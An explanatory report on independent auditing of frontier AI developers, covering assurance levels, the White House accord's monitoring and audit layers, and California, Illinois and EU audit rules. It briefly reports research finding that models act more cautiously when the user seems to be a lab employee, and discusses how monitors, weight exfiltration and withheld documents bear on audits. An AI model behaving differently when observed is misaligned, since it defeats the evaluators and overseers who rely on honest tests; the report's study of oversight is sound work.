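- Reviews take up staff time as well as fees, and some of the cost is fixed, which makes them harder for small companies to afford.
- A reviewer who wants to keep a client may wrongly pass it, and a mistaken finding of non-compliance could unfairly damage a company's reputation.
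- A review of vague commitments can turn into box-ticking.
- Employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will help, or worry about breaking confidentiality agreements.

The researchers suggest remedies for each problem, such as tracking which files reviewers open and offering staff anonymous surveys. Employees' reluctance looks the hardest to fix. Promises of confidentiality may do little to reassure staff at OpenAI, for example, after it fired three researchers who had worked closely with METR.

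### Three uses of outside assessment

AI companies also hire outsiders for work that has little to do with compliance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members of this industry body use outside assessors, and identifies three functions:

- Confirmation: the assessor checks the developer's own work by repeating tests, examining whether they measure the right thing, or following the argument from the results to the release decision.
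- Robustness: the assessor tests the model with different methods, which can include trying to break its safeguards.
- Supplementation: the assessor provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

A limited-assurance review of a framework is closest to confirmation, which can include checking whether the developer's evaluations met its internal requirements. But confirmation often goes further than a limited-assurance review, as it did when METR criticised the design of Anthropic's employee survey. Supplementation is not assurance, and an assessor who helped design a test should not later vouch for it.

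The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, and that models near one may also need robustness testing. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it is partly circular because the developer's own tests may be the main evidence that a model is far from the threshold.

The report does not cover broader auditing practices or regulatory compliance, so a company could use outside assessors for all three functions without anyone checking whether it had followed its framework as a whole.

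### A prototype for single AI systems

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* sets out a way to rate one AI system rather than a whole company. Assessors interview people involved with the system, from leaders to end users, and collect data, code and documents. They then grade 41 topics, from the system's purpose to how the organisation monitors it after launch. They give each topic one grade for the process and another for the outcome.

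These grades determine which of four overall ratings the system receives:

1. The assessors had inadequate access.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline, but there isn't enough evidence that it follows best practice.
4. It follows best practice.

In the *AI Assurance Report* template, assessors give the rating as an opinion "based on the information provided to us". They don't state whether the assurance is limited or reasonable, so a reader would have to judge the strength of the opinion from the lists of interviews and documents.

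In the trial of the document-tagging tool, which its owner had already shut down, the researchers interviewed four employees. They learned that leaders had pushed for the project partly to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. One designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". The public agency's housing tool was still in testing. The researchers interviewed seven people about it, including a user who wanted to know how the model affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out. A compliance review could have missed both problems, because neither organisation had necessarily broken a rule.

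Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance then saw a short presentation of the method. They mostly found it comprehensive and easy to learn, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Another thought the method less applicable to general-purpose AI, which frontier developers build. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and referrals, and received some of their funding through a research centre sponsored by PwC, which sells AI assurance.

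Under the prototype's rule, if the assessors can't grade even one topic because they lack access, the whole system gets the lowest rating, "inadequate access". An accountant facing the same gap could give a qualified conclusion. The rule makes it harder for a company to hide a gap behind an otherwise good result, but it also gives a company that lost one file the same overall rating as one that refused to hand over anything.

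Under this rule, a company that expected to fall short of baseline expectations could also withhold one document and receive "inadequate access" instead, which sounds less damning. But the report rates each stage of the system's life separately, so failings in other stages would still show. In the trials, the researchers didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so if they had applied the rule literally, both systems would probably have received the lowest rating.

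### Whether the higher levels are feasible

The main objection to the AALs is that nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top of the scale. Brundage and colleagues agreed in January, describing AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

The hardest problem is knowing whether the company has left out anything important. Someone could switch off a safety feature in moments, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors also have to see sensitive information without exposing it, and notice changes soon after they happen. Brundage and colleagues propose low-tech and high-tech solutions.

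| Problem | Low-tech answer | High-tech answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding what the company left out | Reward whistleblowers who report it | Account for the company's computing power, so that a hidden training run shows up as a gap |
| Protecting secrets | Vet the auditors and divide sensitive material among them | Use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data |
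| Noticing changes | Give auditors access like an employee's | Install one-way links that send agreed signals out of a data centre |

The low-tech approaches are available now. METR's embedded work at Anthropic is an early example, and GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended in September that developers start hosting such assessments immediately. These assessments could take a cooperative company some of the way to AAL-3, but they would not be enough for AAL-4, which has to work even if the company is trying hard to cheat. The high-tech approaches are much less mature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small models not in commercial use.

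The objection is therefore strong against AAL-4 and weaker against AAL-3, and it gives companies no reason to put off the lower levels. However, an AAL-1 test could make a model look safer than it is, even if nobody at the company intends to deceive the auditors. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research by Transluce that found models behave differently depending on who appears to be using them. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee.

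Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless as none. He also warned that auditors who work and socialise with a company's staff may find it hard to criticise the company.

Access to staff is also less useful if they don't understand the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes AAL-2 and above as the broadest audits anyone has proposed, but notes that even these don't test whether staff understand what they are building. This is a serious gap, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues propose something like an oral exam. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the team responsible,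 who would have to answer without AI help. A team that couldn't show it understood the key parts would have to stop developing that work until it could.

A practitioner doing a limited-assurance review could adopt a small version of this with little extra work. Besides checking that an executive signed the risk assessment before a release, they could ask the executive to explain, without notes, why the remaining risk was acceptable.

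## The White House accord, state laws and who chooses the auditor

Assurance levels are still only a proposal, but six AI companies have already promised to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year. Two states also passed laws on AI audits in 2026. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, while California regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. The developer picks its own auditor under both the accord and the Illinois law, but a limited-assurance report could probably satisfy only the accord.

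### The accord and its deadlines

The accord is one page long and voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits. First, each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, partly to stop them from hacking other systems. Second, an internal team will check that this monitoring works. The third layer, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), is "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The fourth is a committee of independent directors, which will receive the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

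Trump called these standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord itself had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

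| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the board committee, which will check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

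The order is awkward because an auditor could start work a month before the company must have standards to audit against. In January the auditor could still comment on the design of the controls, but an auditor who wanted six months of records under the new standards might have to wait until August 2027.

The wording of the promise also changed between September and December. The companies will now hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to the White House, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That is different from checking a company's controls. An evaluator could spend months trying to make a model misbehave without learning whether anyone at the company reads the alerts. OpenAI linked its November agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire to the accord, so it may think it has already kept this promise. Most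 of the work under those agreements concerns models and their training, so that view is fairly convincing under the December wording but less so under the September wording.

### What a company could do and still comply

The accord doesn't set a level of assurance, so a company could choose limited assurance. But the accord calls for an assessment of whether controls are "operating as intended", which means assessing their operating effectiveness, and a limited review doesn't cover that by default. A report that OpenAI published its framework updates on time would therefore not satisfy the accord, even if the practitioner had checked every update.

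A suitable assertion might read: "From February to July 2027, our monitors ran on every training run, and staff reviewed each serious alert within a day." The practitioner could compare a list of training runs with the monitoring records, read some alerts, and ask the company to stage a harmless breach to see whether the monitors caught it. The assertion would have to cover training because the accord does. The hypothetical review of OpenAI's framework was mostly about models already released, so it would cover only part of what the company promised in the accord.

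An American accounting firm might have to carry out a full examination, because it is probably barred from doing limited reviews of compliance or of the controls over compliance. Agreed-upon procedures might not satisfy the accord, because they produce a list of findings, and it is doubtful that such a list counts as an assessment of whether the controls work.

Avani Desai, chief executive of the certification firm Schellman, warns in a Fortune opinion article that nothing in the accord stops a company from hiring an auditor to examine one minor control (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Desai notes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Customers may take a favourable report with a narrow scope as an endorsement of the whole system. Schellman sells such assessments, and Desai's remedies, which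 include minimum qualifications and accreditation, would probably bring it business. But the warning is sound. OpenAI and Apollo are already arguing about how much of the company an assessment should cover, and that argument is public only because Apollo's head of research chose to complain.

The audit has no deadline, and there is no promise to publish the result. Limited assurance may be enough for the directors on the committee, who will see the result and can ask the auditor for more work if the report is thin, but the public may learn only that the company hired an auditor. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has suggested that auditors could report to boards while the government keeps the power to verify compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Another vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, heads the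 FTC, which based its 2011 case against Facebook on the company's promises to its users. A company that advertised an audit it never had could conceivably face a similar charge.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but does not require them to let an outsider check their compliance. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that before releasing a model, a developer must publish a report that describes the role of any third-party evaluators. A developer that used no evaluators can say so and still comply.

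A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have made audits mandatory, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Lawfare. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they concluded that transparency was not enough without independent verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) cites their report and argues that, without a strong verification requirement, the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers supports this argument, because SB 53 does not assign an independent auditor to read the records that could settle the complaint.

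In November, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53. The title refers to the policy it sees in the law, under which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* defends the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies, but concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI. So far California has relied on companies' claims more than it has verified them. A yearly limited-assurance review of each framework would be a cheap way to start correcting this, at least for commitments precise enough to check.

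### SB 813 and AB 1405

Newsom signed two further laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a voluntary credential for AI auditors but does not require developers to hire an auditor that holds it. The final text, available on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page, requires a state agency to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which have shown that they can assess the risks of AI systems. An IVO can charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. It must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and on any changes to its funding that bear on its independence.

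From 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term covers audits of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. A limited-assurance review of a developer's framework would probably qualify, because SB 53 legally requires developers to follow their frameworks, but a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon probably would not.

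The auditor's report must describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards, what the auditor could not cover, and how to fix any deficiencies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Mondaq does not list a level of assurance among the required contents, so either a limited review or a full audit could apparently satisfy the law. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or use anyone who was responsible for the subject at the company in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the independence and reporting rules, presumably because their profession already has its own rules.

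The bill's limits on auditors joining the companies they audit became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The digests on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page show that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply to OpenAI the day after signing a favourable report on the company.

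Newsom sped up both laws with an executive order on 18 September. The criteria for IVOs are now due by 1 May 2027. The register should open in 2027, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the date. The order also gave state officials until 16 November to recommend whether to place IVOs inside AI companies and have them verify safety frameworks.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is much like California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days, but neither law requires an audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

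Illinois requires each large developer to hire an independent third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit its compliance with the state's new AI safety law and assess its internal controls. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and report whether the company has "substantially complied". Because the law also requires the company to comply with its own framework, this is close to a full audit of a governance framework.

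A limited-assurance report would probably not meet the Illinois requirement. The auditor there has to report whether the company complied and explain each deviation, but a practitioner who writes that "nothing came to our attention" has not stated that the company complied. A limited-assurance review could still be a useful rehearsal in 2027, and Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit.

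A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law requires audits only of companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the first penalty is less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. The company must also publish a redacted copy of the audit report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it, which may put more pressure on it than the penalties.

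| | White House accord | Illinois | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a developer have to hire an auditor? | It has promised to, but the promise is voluntary | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
| Criteria | The company's intentions for its own controls | The Illinois law, which includes following the company's framework | The state law that the company has to comply with |
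| Auditor's qualifications | Undefined | Competence, including expertise in frontier model safety | Registration from 2029, with IVO status as an optional extra |
| Who receives the report? | A board committee | The state, and the public in redacted form | The company |
| Would limited assurance do? | Probably, if it covers whether controls worked | Probably not | Apparently |

It is unclear who will audit AI developers in Illinois. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in a newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that the law describes a profession that does not exist. This is a little too pessimistic, because an accounting firm could team up with an evaluation organisation, as Homewood and colleagues recommend for compliance reviews. But such teams may be hard to assemble. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told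 Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, and that any role without a match "can't be audited".

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show compliance with the AI Act, focuses mainly on testing models. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. A limited-assurance review of release records would not count as this testing. The code also provides for outside assurance on a company's risk management where appropriate. A limited-assurance review would fit there, but a company could decide that its internal checks were enough.

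### The case for licensed verifiers

SB 813 began as a more ambitious idea, sponsored by Fathom, a nonprofit that Andrew Freedman co-founded and runs. In Freedman's scheme, the government decides what outcomes AI developers must achieve and licenses private organisations to check whether they do. Developers who volunteer for certification get some protection from lawsuits, and a verifier that fails to uphold the government's standards can lose its licence. Freedman believes this would "insulate the facts" about AI safety from political decisions about what to do with them. Competing verifiers would also have a reason to develop better tests, and could probably do so faster than a legislature could rewrite a law.

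Keller Scholl, a policy analyst, calls the idea "catastrophically flawed" in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Scholl compares the verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which also had government certification. Banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate the packages. If one agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could take it to another. An honest agency would lose business immediately, whereas a lenient one would face penalties only years later, never large enough to put it out of business.

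Scholl also doubts that customers would insist on strict verifiers. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code because they would suffer in a fire. But someone buying an AI system may prefer one with fewer restrictions, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

The analogy is persuasive about incentives, though bad auditors do sometimes lose business because of their reputation. Scholl acknowledges that clients abandoned Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. X switched from FTI to BDO after a critical audit, which looks a little like shopping for a rating, although the public record doesn't establish why X switched. A law that lets companies change auditors freely leaves open the possibility that they do so to get a more favorable audit.

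The final version of SB 813 is less exposed to Scholl's criticism than Freedman's scheme, because a lenient certificate helps a developer less. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) page, an early draft would have led courts to presume that a developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to an injured person's case but doesn't settle it. However, the legislature also removed the plan for the state to write minimum safety standards, a change that the software industry group BSA welcomed. The state can remove an IVO's designation for misconduct or conflicts of interest, but it has no safety standard of its own for showing that an IVO was too easy on a client.

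### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who picks the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment run with the state's environmental regulator. Under the existing system, each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution and sent the results to the regulator.

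The researchers changed the rules for a random half of 473 factories. They randomly assigned an auditor to each factory in that half and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements without warning the auditor. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

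Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules and were more honest under the new ones. This suggests the problem was the incentives rather than a few dishonest firms. But because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment can't establish how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements.

### What would work for AI

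An AI developer's auditor faces the same temptation to please the client, though this does not mean AI auditors are as dishonest as Gujarat's were. Gujarat's solutions would only partly work for AI. Repeat checks suit pollution limits because the limits are numbers, and two technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar results. Such checks would work about as well for dated approvals, incident logs and test scores, but not for a commitment such as OpenAI's holistic judgment about risk tiers, because two honest auditors could disagree about it.

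The threat of a repeat check is probably the easiest part to copy. If a regulator had a second team redo part of one in five AI audits, chosen at random, an auditor who did one audit a year would have a 67% chance of at least one repeat check within five years (1 − 0.8^5). Repeat checks would matter most if auditors received a fixed fee, which removes the incentive to please the client but also rewards auditors for doing as little as possible.

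Central payment looks feasible too. Illinois can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its law, and the legislature could extend those fees to pay for auditors. Central payment would remove one source of pressure on an evaluator such as Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly. But even METR, which funds its own work, needs Anthropic's permission for access, and the fear of losing access may lead an evaluator to soften a report, as the fear of losing a fee might.

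Random assignment would address this, but it is harder to arrange for AI developers than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories and an established market of auditors. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and few organisations are qualified to audit them. Some of those organisations will have conflicts of interest, and a developer could reasonably object to a randomly chosen auditor who works for its closest competitor. A regulator could vet the auditors first and then draw at random from those without a conflict.

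Scholl thinks random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better safety tests. That would happen if every auditor had the same chance of selection, but a regulator could give more assignments to auditors whose work held up when a second team repeated it. Auditors would then compete on accuracy instead of on keeping clients happy.

The six signatories could take a smaller step before 31 December by having the independent directors hire the auditor. American listed companies already do this for their financial audits, through the board's audit committee. The company would still pay, but the executives whose controls are under review would no longer choose the auditor.

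None of these changes would help an auditor who agrees to too narrow a scope. Cooley warns that an audit report can become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in a lawsuit, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in their audits. A cautious company therefore has a reason to limit the scope and keep its frankest documents with its lawyers, even if it has no say in choosing the auditor. A regulator that assigned auditors would also have to set a minimum scope and require auditors to report anything the company withheld.
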